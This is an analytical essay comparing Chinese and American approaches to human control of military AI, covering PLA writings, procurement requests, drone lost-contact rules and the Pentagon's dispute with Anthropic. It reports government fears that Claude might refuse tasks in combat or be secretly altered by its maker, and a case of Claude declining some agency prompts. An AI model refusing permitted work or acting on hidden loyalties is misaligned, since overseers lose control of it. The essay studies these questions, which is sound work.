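The authors of these articles and papers doubt the people who will use AI as well as the technology. The PLA has a phrase, the "five incapables", for officers who struggle to do the following:

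- judge a situation independently
- understand the intent of higher authorities
- make their own operational decisions
- deploy forces
- deal with the unexpected

Mission command requires most of these abilities. The PLA is thus quite open about distrusting its officers' competence, and Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether it uses advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. That would fit the substitution thesis, but they present it as a future possibility.

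Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI models cannot take responsibility, so their users must understand the software's limits and make clear who is accountable. A writer in *PLA Daily* compares AI to a violin, whose sound depends on the player. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software selects, and of errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them.

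The remedies Chinese writers propose are mostly training and better presentation, such as standard courses on AI, collections of worked examples, and software that lays out its options in a form a commander can judge. For decision-support systems, then, they seem to think of control as something a competent user exercises, much as American officers do when they write about trust and training.

Wang and colleagues found no article specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI. They found this striking because other Chinese government departments were regulating AI-generated content at the time, including output that defames the PLA. One explanation they offer is that the PLA assumes any AI it uses already meets the party's political requirements. They say this needs more research.

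The gap is less telling than it sounds. Political reliability, in the sense that Chinese regulators care about, concerns what a chatbot writes, so an army could have a politically reliable chatbot and still be unable to stop one of its own drones. The selection of journals also matters, because it includes *Acta Armamentarii*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, where an essay on party leadership would be out of place. It omits journals on political work and *China Military Science*, which published the article on mission command.

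The RAND team also found little about AI that acts beyond human control, or about escalation. This seems to contradict Bresnick, who reports that most of the writers he studied worried about strategic stability. His search terms explain some of the difference. Another reason may be that the subject is more a topic for scholars of international relations than for people who design missile guidance. Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in these risks, leave them to civilian experts, or discuss them only in classified or internal journals.

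The finding still counts against the view that a party army has a special fear of independent machines. Such a fear should be easiest to find in articles about swarms that make their own decisions, but those articles mostly deal with keeping the drones in formation, sharing out targets and maintaining communications.

### What "human control" permits

The *PLA Daily* formula that the commander decides leaves room for a great deal of automation. In January 2025 two writers from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described in the newspaper a new way of assigning strikes. It resembles a delivery app that passes each order to a suitable driver. In Wang and colleagues' translation, headquarters would issue a list of targets in real time without choosing the weapons beforehand. Software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and "autonomously"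 close the kill chain.

A commander who approved the target list could truthfully say he made the decision, even though software chose the weapon and when to fire it. American policy also allows this, since Directive 3000.09 lets a commander exercise his judgement before launch.

The number of machines makes closer supervision unrealistic. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested swarms in which one operator controls more than 200 drones. If the operator spent five seconds checking each drone's next action, one round would take nearly 17 minutes. The operator could stop the whole swarm, or perhaps part of it, but could not approve every attack.

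China's diplomatic position also leaves room for weapons with little human control. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) finds "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the relationship between people and weapons, even though China has repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In a paper submitted to the UN talks in 2018, China gave such weapons five characteristics, including the absence of human control throughout the whole task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five, so a swarm with a working stop signal would fall outside the ban, however little its operator did between launch and impact.

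Chinese legal scholars have also debated control of AI. Several articles in Bresnick's collection discuss "meaningful human control" in terms of international law and raise problems familiar from the Western debate, such as whether anyone can control a weapon whose decisions nobody can explain.

Like earlier ones, official Chinese statements since 2025 call for human control without specifying who the human is. Some are directed at the United States. In February 2025, after Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of its AI, an official PLA social media account warned of "immeasurable risks to the world" and cautioned the United States against opening Pandora's box. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Wang and colleagues cite both as examples of PLA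 thinking about what adversaries might do with AI. Because both are complaints about too little American restraint, they are poor evidence of how much restraint the PLA wants for itself.

### The caged commander

The best-known evidence that party control shapes Chinese military AI is a 2024 South China Morning Post article by Chen, *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*. Chen reported that researchers had built a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. It held supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but existed only in a laboratory. He wrote that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces, and that the military must obey the principle that "the Party commands the gun". Only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

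The story fits the argument because Chen says the party's monopoly on command kept the PLA's apparent AI general confined. That explanation is his own, and he attributes to the research team, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, only the view that military AI has potential and risks and that their project offers a "viable" solution to the problem.

The paper behind the story is probably *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025). The lead author, subject and journal match, although the news report calls the journal, *Command Control and Simulation*, "Common Control & Simulation". The newspaper dates the paper to May 2024, but the journal issue is from February 2025. The journal may have released the paper online first, or the team may have published two papers on the same project.

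The abstract gives a practical reason for the work and does not mention the party. A simulation of a large joint operation needs somebody to command the simulated forces, and existing systems cannot make those decisions themselves. Jia and his co-authors wanted to run simulations with no human in the loop. Testing a campaign plan 1,000 times with human commanders would take more than five years if each game lasted two days, while software could run many games at once.

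This also explains why the researchers would copy a human commander's flaws, which Chen presents as a curiosity. A simulated general who never made mistakes would make a weak plan look good. Jia and colleagues based their model on a theory of "natural" decision-making, presumably the psychological work which holds that experienced people under pressure recognise a familiar kind of situation and try the first workable response instead of comparing every option.

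The word "viable" may have changed its meaning between the paper's abstract and the news report. The abstract calls the virtual commander a "feasible solution" to the difficulty of running simulations without people, while the news report describes a "viable" solution to a dilemma about the potential and dangers of military AI. If the two words translate the same Chinese phrase, the original problem had nothing to do with restraining AI. Later coverage went further, with the EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* reporting that the researchers' own paper contends that the party commands the gun.

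The virtual commander was used only in simulation because its designers built it to command simulated forces. American war games have used computer-generated forces for decades, and the absence of those forces from the battlefield is not usually seen as a sign that Washington distrusts its generals.

Chen may still be right that party rules would keep such a system out of a real headquarters. But the principle he cites concerns who has authority over the army. An AI system that faithfully carried out the CMC's orders would not obviously violate it, any more than an obedient general does. To show that the principle limits AI, a researcher would need a PLA text that applies it to AI.

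### What a PLA author cannot publish

None of these writers expresses the fear that would best support the argument, that a disloyal officer might turn obedient machines against the party. Their silence is weak evidence that they do not hold it, because a PLA author could hardly publish a suggestion that the army's generals might rebel. Bresnick warns that self-censorship may have affected the texts he studied and that the state may have removed whole publications from the record. Lim found a similar silence about whether false reports from frightened officers could spoil the data that military AI depends on, and concluded that open sources cannot show whether PLA writers had missed the problem or could not mention it.

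But censorship cannot explain every missing argument. No editor would object to an article arguing that AI must obey the party, that political commissars should supervise its use, or that the CMC should hold the override for important systems, and authors who wanted to please the party would have good reason to write one. The rarity of such arguments in *PLA Daily* is therefore much better evidence than the absence of articles about mutinous generals.

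The public writing offers little support for the claim that the PLA wants human control over AI in order to preserve party control. Most of the reasons Chinese writers give would also make sense in an American journal. The party may privately fear what its officers could do with AI, and perhaps discusses this in internal documents. A regulation that gave a party committee the power to stop an AI system would be stronger evidence of this motive than any of these articles, because it would have to specify who has that power.

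## What do the two defence establishments buy and require?

A PLA author can write that humans must control AI without giving anything up, but a buyer who insists on it has to give up money, time or performance. If the third step of the argument is right, the PLA should give up more for this control than the US military does. Both governments hide their most sensitive purchases. In the public record, each gives up some money, time or performance to control the companies that supply its AI, but there is much less sign of either doing so for a better way to stop the AI itself.

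### What PLA units ask companies to build

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals that PLA units published in 2023 and 2024. In these documents, a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. The team searched a larger collection for keywords, then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each document concerned AI, translate the requests and extract the main details. The researchers then read a large part of the set themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

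They defined AI broadly enough to include data labelling, specialised chips and autonomous vehicles, so the total covers more than AI systems. Their first report on the collection is about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

Some units wanted decision-support software that gathers news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Others wanted help allocating resources or coordinating forces on land, at sea and in the air. The requests for targeting tools mostly concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. That work comes before anyone decides to fire, so there is no reason to expect many of these requests to mention an override.

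The requests most relevant to the argument are for systems that direct many machines at once. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft simultaneously over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted software that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and that takes feedback from people or other programs while it runs. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick's follow-up from April 2026, describes a request for a system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

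Probasco and two colleagues note that such software can centralise command. A control system with a reach of 200 miles could put the switch in a distant headquarters, where a leader who distrusted his field officers might want it, but it would also suit any air force with long-range drones. In a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article on their findings, reproduced in QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the three note that some Chinese requests look strikingly like the Pentagon's programme for linking sensors, headquarters and weapons across the services.

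Many requests gave the winning company only three to six months and usually a small sum. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was buying prototypes and did not expect most of them to succeed. Such deadlines leave little room for testing. The captain's drones at the bridge needed about 300 successful trials to show that their stop signal fails less than 1% of the time. That is more than three trials a day over a three-month contract, and the rate would have to be higher because testing can't start until a prototype exists. Running that many trials is much harder with real aircraft than in simulation. But a prototype may not need such proof, since the PLA could test the few that work before giving them to troops.

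### Overrides and explanations

Probasco and colleagues describe dozens of PLA requests, but none for an override, software that explains its output, or human approval of what the software does. The nearest equivalents are requests for displays that would help network operators notice anomalies. Testing comes up in connection with deepfakes, encryption and quantum computing, but never as a condition for a system that advises commanders or directs drones. PLA buyers can be exacting about other things. For example, one request for face-recognition cameras set a maximum error rate of one in 10 million.

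On its face, this counts against the claim that the PLA pays more for control. But the evidence is weaker than 9,000 documents would suggest:

- The authors left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later reports, and an off switch matters most for those.
- They found no requests for major weapons systems, and classified purchases are outside their collection.
- They were looking for capabilities that might threaten US forces. A routine clause about an emergency stop would have been easy to pass over.
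- They did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several uses at once.
- They do not know which products worked or whether any unit adopted them.

Other researchers would also struggle to check the point, because the requests are no longer online and the authors withhold their references, although they invite questions. The authors also did not read American solicitations in the same way, so even a full count of Chinese requests for overrides would not show which country wants them more.

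The PLA does ask for technology to control people. Some units wanted tools that recover deleted data from phones, look for gambling in payment records, or score people by the risky websites they have registered on. One request was for software to screen the online activity of thousands of people. Researchers who studied the requests suspect that the PLA means to use some of these tools on its own personnel, to catch insider threats, but they cannot tell from the wording whether the targets are soldiers or civilians. If they are right, the requests fit the possibility that a distrustful ruler would spend money on watching his officers rather than replacing them. Monitoring its own personnel would not set China apart, since a 2011 executive order requires American agencies with classified networks to run their own insider-threat programmes.

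### Doubts about the officers

The authors argue, with varying confidence, that the PLA has a special reason to want decision-support systems. Their executive summary states as fact that the PLA sees the systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. In their conclusions, they write only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them because it does not trust its officers' decision-making skills. In Foreign Affairs, they write that China's political and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command".

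None of the quoted requests mentions the quality of officers. The footnote to the careful version of the claim cites an earlier article by Bresnick, not a procurement document. The inference may well be correct, since the PLA complains about officers who cannot judge a situation or make their own decisions. But an army with excellent officers could have published the same 9,000 requests, so the requests are weak evidence for the substitution thesis.

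This doubt is also about skill, which gives a leader a reason to buy more AI but no particular reason to put more controls on it. A Foreign Affairs article by the same writers raises the concern that the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as an alternative to its officers, whereas US forces require "appropriate levels of human judgment". If that happened, the PLA would be giving up human control in the hope of better decisions, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. The article draws the contrast with the United States too sharply, because the American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which does not cover software that only makes recommendations.

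McFaul and Bresnick wrote their April follow-up to persuade Congress to limit China's access to American chips, so it covers computing power more than command. They concede that public documents do not support broad claims about which AI systems the PLA has adopted. They have promised further reports on the PLA's purchases of language models and computing power.

### Speed and testing at the Pentagon

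Chinese buyers' priorities have to be pieced together, but Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has announced his. His January strategy sets a 30-day target for new models and lists testing among the "blockers". Its demand for "any lawful use" appears in a passage on responsible AI, under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism".

The department had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check major weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, roughly half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The armed services still run most tests themselves, but the office now has far fewer staff to tell Congress and the secretary when those tests are too lenient. In August 2025 the department also moved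 its digital and AI office, which evaluates AI models, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later led the negotiations with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

The fullest public account of how the Pentagon tests a commercial model comes from the lawsuit that followed those negotiations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people would say. Anthropic does not supervise the testing. The department also spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it to support classified work.

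The Pentagon therefore accepted a long delay to be sure of the supplier, but its strategy now aims to install the product within 30 days. That is probably enough time to repeat a fixed set of prompts on a new model, but not to learn how officers behave after several weeks of relying on it. The PLA's schedule of three to six months is not directly comparable, because Chinese companies have to build something in that time, while the Pentagon wants to install software that already exists. Still, judging by these schedules, neither buyer seems willing to wait for better control.

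### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

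In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

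Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that his designation under one law, which is aimed at sabotage by an "adversary", was illegal, and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers risks from "any person", and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held a supplier can be a risk without having hostile motives. The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile motives.

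For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. Contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

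### Control of the model or of the supplier?

The Pentagon made several claims against Anthropic, and some of them were about how Claude might behave.

| Claim | What it concerns | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation | The supplier's access to the model | The government dropped this for versions already in use |
| Anthropic could secretly change Claude before delivery | The supplier's influence through training | Lin found no basis for expecting sabotage; the appeals court accepted that training could constrain operations |
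| Claude might refuse a task in combat | The model's behaviour | The appeals court found the fear reasonable |
| Anthropic wanted a say in operations | The supplier's authority | Lin found no evidence of any demand beyond the terms of use |
| Anthropic's terms forbid lawful uses | The supplier's authority | Neither side disputes it |

The government's claim about refusal comes closest to a concern about controllability, but its factual basis is thin. The government relied partly on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where Claude declined some prompts. According to Lin, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Her court also found that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it.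 Anthropic's limits on use were only promises in a contract.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. At the hearing in May, one majority judge called Claude a "fundamental black box" and another stressed its unpredictability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of that kind. Unpredictability therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors.

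Hegseth's conduct suggests that he wanted control over the supplier. At the February meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being unsafe, according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. His complaint was that other companies "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. He would probably not have tried to force Anthropic to deliver a model whose behaviour he feared.

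Michael gave the same reason on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as objecting that Anthropic's terms rule out uses the department needs, including battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans go well beyond the two limits at issue in Lin's ruling, so he may have been thinking of older terms or the public version.

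Anthropic's case was more about the model, resting on what Claude could and could not do reliably, so the two sides were arguing about different things. They may have disagreed less about the uses than the quarrel implies. WFMD, a local radio station, quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That wording would still allow weapons that a human launches and does not supervise afterwards, which Anthropic might still have refused. But if the department had no plans for either use, it was fighting mainly over who had the right to forbid them.

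The clearest public example of a government fearing that AI has hidden loyalties, and that outsiders could alter it, is American. The argument about China would lead us to expect both fears from a party that distrusts its officers. Department lawyers told Lin's court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to suit its own moral and policy judgements. Trump and Hegseth justified their orders by the authority of the commander-in-chief. They did not mention the freedom of junior officers, so mission command does not explain what they did. Feaver's account of civilians who want to keep decisions for themselves explains it better.

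Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Any army would find that hard to accept. Mission command would suffer if a captain had to wait for a company's permission, and in China the company's power to grant or refuse it would weaken the party's control over the military.

Lin's ruling suggests that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The appeals court found that Anthropic was excluded for refusing the contract term, not for its public statements. In both explanations, the model's behaviour was secondary.

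### Who gave something up?

The United States gave up Claude. If Hegseth meant what he said about its capabilities, he accepted a worse model, or at least a costly change of model, in return for control over his suppliers. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors would have to redesign products that used Claude. Removing it also took time. US forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon has not published a comparison with rival models that would show how much performance it lost.

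The freedom the department gained does not help an officer stop a system that goes wrong, so it does not count as demand for governability.

Anthropic lost its standing with the Pentagon because it kept the limits, and it estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had commercial reasons to care about its reputation for safety, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion in November despite the dispute. Still, no army in either country has publicly given up as much to keep a restriction on military AI.

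The PLA also restricts its choice of suppliers to keep control over them, which can leave it with weaker AI. Many of its requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the most inventive companies, and many require domestic technology. But the PLA makes exceptions when it wants performance. Its units ask for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China without a licence.

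DeepSeek also spares the PLA the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic. The company publishes its models for anyone to download, so a unit can run one on its own computers and no supplier can withdraw it. A Chinese company would also take a much greater risk than Anthropic did by arguing with the army in public. Beijing may therefore have fewer disputes with suppliers because the Party's authority over them is already settled, as the theory of party control would predict. That gives the PLA less reason to pay for control over a supplier in any single purchase.

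Of the two countries' public requirements for the machines themselves, the American Directive 3000.09 sacrifices the most performance. It requires a weapon to break off when it cannot stay within its limits, so the weapon will sometimes miss a target it could have hit. The PLA has published no comparable rule. It may have a secret one, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own, so this difference does not establish that US forces want control more. Still, the best public evidence of a military accepting weaker weapons for the sake of control comes from the United States, the country that the argument expects to care less about control.

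Probasco and colleagues have yet to publish their reports on robots and autonomous vehicles, which could change this assessment. A PLA request for a drone should specify what the drone does when it loses contact, and might name the headquarters that can recall it. If many PLA requests accepted less range or speed to maintain contact, and American requests for similar drones did not, the third step of the argument would have the evidence it now lacks.

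## Can central command keep AI under control in battle?

All four steps of the argument are about the control the PLA wants, and even a detailed PLA request for a drone would show only that. In a war, an enemy will try to break that control, and an army that depends on one long radio link can lose it early. Wanting control and keeping it are still connected, because a headquarters that expects to lose its link has to decide beforehand what its machines should do then. Central command also needs accurate information from below, which may be missing even when the link holds.

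### Forty drones and no signal

Suppose a theatre headquarters on the Chinese coast sends 40 armed drones to an area of sea 300 kilometres away and insists on approving each attack. If the drones receive an enemy warship's last known position, but jamming cuts the link before anyone approves an attack, their programmers must have decided in advance what the drones do next.

| Rule for lost contact | What it keeps | What it gives up |
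|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait | Headquarters' authority and a human decision | Speed |
| Return to base | Headquarters' authority and a human decision | The attack |
| Follow preset rules | Speed, and the limits set at launch | Human judgement about this particular ship |
| Take orders from the nearest Chinese warship | Speed and a human decision | Headquarters' authority |

Waiting makes the enemy warship harder to find. At 30 knots it covers about 9 kilometres in ten minutes, so the drones would have to search a circle of some 270 square kilometres, growing to about 2,400 after half an hour. The drones also run short of fuel, so waiting only postpones the choice between the other three rules.

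If drones return home when their communications are jammed, the enemy can defeat the attack with a jammer alone. The drones also might not find their way back, because satellite navigation can be jammed too. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) cites a Chinese article on a Russian anti-drone gun, used in Ukraine, that can suppress the signals of four satellite navigation systems, including China's Beidou.

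Preset rules let headquarters control only the situations it foresaw at launch. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire ten minutes after the jamming began, nobody could transmit the news to the drones.

Handing control to a nearby captain puts 40 armed drones under an officer whom headquarters may also be unable to reach. In a hypothetical arrangement based on the PLA's system of shared command, the drones would attack only after both the captain and the ship's commissar entered a code. This would take seconds and would stop one disloyal officer from acting alone. But every ship that might take over would need the codes, which would give a plotter more potential recruits and an enemy more places to steal codes from.

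A centralised army that wants its drones to fight through jamming therefore has to trust either a junior officer or a machine. If it trusts neither, it has to let the mission fail. That might be acceptable on a peacetime patrol, but probably not during an invasion of Taiwan.

### What PLA authors propose

The PLA has mainly tried to keep control by building communication links meant to survive in battle. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces this effort back decades, through underground fibre-optic cables, satellites and short-wave radio. Kania judges that the PLA learned from American and NATO networks but made its own more resilient and redundant. In April 2024 the PLA also created an Information Support Force, which reports directly to the CMC and probably runs the networks that joint command depends on.

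Drones are harder to keep connected than headquarters. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, a survey of Chinese lessons from Ukraine, finds that strategists are calling for better protection against jamming, such as guidance by fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, which the drone unreels as it flies, but the cable reaches tens of kilometres at most, so the operator has to be near the fight. Fibre would keep a human in control of the drone without giving a distant theatre commander any more control over the operator.

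Other Chinese writers prefer to give machines authority in advance. Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, an article from the PLA Navy's newspaper, write that intelligent uncrewed systems can attack "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand". They see this as an advantage because a valuable target may appear only briefly and a distant headquarters takes time to respond. Their example is the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, but it is a poor one because a human crew flew the drone by remote control.

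The newspaper ran the article in a series meant to help sailors understand Xi's call for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Its editors evidently saw no conflict between the chairman's wishes and a weapon that works without its headquarters. This weakens the claim that party control makes the PLA especially wary of autonomy. But the article describes what such weapons could do without specifying who would grant the authority to operate this way, or how widely.

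Another proposal, in a *PLA Daily* article on China Military Online (2023), is for a nearby crew to control uncrewed craft that accompany its own. Each uncrewed craft would carry out the crew's orders with relative autonomy, within a starting state, an end state and limits set for the task, while keeping formation and avoiding threats by itself. The article expresses doubt that such a group could depend entirely on the crew's control in a fast and confusing fight. The scheme resembles a mission order, with a tank commander or pilot acting as the superior.

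Swarm researchers also assume that links will fail. In June 2026, SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* reported on software from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, designed to keep a swarm hunting for targets under jamming and in very poor visibility. *Overview of the Development of Distributed Cross-Domain Collaborative Unmanned Operations Technology*, by Wei, He and colleagues, describes a general shift from central platforms to networks of uncrewed craft. Its lead author belongs to a PLA unit.

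Chinese state television has compared a new drone swarm to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. The comparison suggests tight control, but each drone supposedly makes its own decisions, so the swarm might well keep operating if it lost contact with its operator. Jamestown repeats a bolder claim, that 200 small drones released by a Chinese mothership kept 95% of their formation under heavy interference in Syria. That claim comes from a Chinese blogging platform. Even if it is true, drones that stay in formation by signalling to each other may still be cut off from headquarters.

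Like the engineers whose articles Bresnick read, these writers do not treat central control as a fixed requirement. Kania likewise found the PLA's wider debate about command fairly pragmatic compared with American and NATO discussions at the time, focused more on what would work in battle than on preserving traditional human control as an absolute rule. She adds that PLA leaders still value the human element.

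### What Western analysts expect

*The Limits of China's NCO Corps and Future Warfare* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by an American sergeant major, expects Chinese units to have trouble when communications fail, because they would have to act more independently than they practise in peacetime. China's sergeants have become much better technicians, but their authority to make tactical decisions has not grown as fast. The article cites Russian units in Ukraine that struggled when plans broke down, but warns that Russia's experience does not predict China's and that decentralised leadership does not guarantee success.

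Kania would probably call this too pessimistic. A November 2024 article in *PLA Daily* urged the army to make full use of frontline commanders' "subjective initiative", and she thinks theatre commands are training to mix central and local decisions. She also warns against dismissing a decade of work on the "five incapables", the PLA's list of its officers' failings.

Other analysts expect software to fill the gap. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises a Diplomat article on PLA-linked research into swarms for fighting in cities, especially in Taiwan. The article concludes that the PLA wants to delegate battlefield decisions to AI and strike with minimal human oversight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) expects AI to let the PLA fly more drones with the same number of operators or fewer, and with less training. It also expects better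 data links to extend the drones' range.

The two expectations are compatible. An army whose sergeants rarely make decisions has more reason to let software decide when radio contact fails. When the PLA's National University of Defense Technology announced a war-gaming program in 2020, it praised the program's progress from "waiting on instructions" to "taking the initiative", the same change that advocates of mission command want in officers. That would be consistent with the substitution thesis.

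### Unauthorised attacks in a crisis

Either kind of trust could lead to an attack that Beijing did not want. Even in RAND's middle scenario for the PLA, where mission command only partly takes hold, some frontline forces act without approval. Machines might also act on outdated orders. The risk grows with the number of drone groups. If each of 50 groups had an independent 2% chance of making an attack that no commander would have approved, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 64%.

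A drone that loses contact may also be unable to distinguish a broken antenna or a storm from a deliberate attack. Drones ordered to return when contact fails will be useless if the war has started, while drones ordered to continue could start a war because of a broken antenna. Headquarters could set drones to return in peacetime and continue in wartime. This keeps the choice with senior leaders, but the setting is most likely to be wrong in the hours when a crisis is turning into a war, which is also when an enemy would want to jam communications.

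In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter gives a reason to think drone incidents might be less dangerous. In March 2023 Russian fighters brought down an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and probably expected no retaliation because nobody was aboard. Months earlier, Russian aircraft had nearly shot down a British plane with a crew, which officials thought could have escalated severely. However, people carried out both attacks, and the incidents differed in whether the target had a crew. If a Chinese drone sank an American ship, the sailors' deaths would matter as much as if a pilot had sunk it. Beijing might insist that the drone had acted alone, but it has said for years that humans always control its weapons, so Washington might not believe that claim.

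### Reports that nobody dares to correct

Even with a working link, headquarters can lose control if it receives false information. Lim found that *PLA Daily* takes bad data seriously. Some 340 of its articles connect AI with training data, data quality or similar subjects, including 9 in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Their share of the newspaper's AI coverage rose from under 1% in 2018 to about 3% in 2025, so the increase is not just a result of the newspaper writing more about AI.

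The articles are technically competent. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data could direct fire at secondary targets, or that a system tested on too few kinds of examples may score well but perform badly in the field. The newspaper also writes about lying. It used the phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and 50 to 70 of its articles a year include terms for false or concealed reporting. The 2026 jump is probably due in part to the CMC's new disciplinary rules against fabricated training results, which the newspaper would be expected to publicise.

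Lim's main finding is that none of the well over a hundred articles that mention AI and data integrity together connects the purges, or the false reports that frightened officers send upwards, with the data that military AI would learn from. He searched for this connection with several sets of terms and found only discussions of civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws in datasets.

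Lim argues that an army that cannot name a problem in its own press cannot debate it there or build habits to contain it. He is right about the press but may overstate the practical effect. Inspectors can punish an officer for inventing results without discussing why he did it, and the PLA has internal journals that outsiders do not see. Punishment may not help much, though, because an officer who already fears being punished for poor results would then have to hide the invented ones too.

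False reports do most damage to software that reads human reports. A decision-support system that compares units may rely on readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files, all written by people with careers to protect. Suppose such a system has to choose the best prepared of three brigades for a landing:

| Brigade | True readiness | Reported readiness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 90 |
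| C | 55 | 92 |

The software recommends C, the worst. If every commander had added the same ten points, the ranking would have stayed the same and engineers could have corrected for the error. But commanders with the most to hide tend to exaggerate most, so the error is largest where accuracy matters most. The general can reject the recommendation, and in that sense a human controls the system, but he has no reason to reject it because his staff have read the same exaggerated reports.

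Targeting and undersea-tracking software learns mainly from camera, radar and sonar data, which inflated readiness reports do not affect. Lim concludes that false reporting would do the most harm in the systems meant to compensate for distrusted commanders. Language models could widen the problem because they work largely on written text. Kania describes growing PLA interest in military versions, including proposals for command systems made up of several AI agents.

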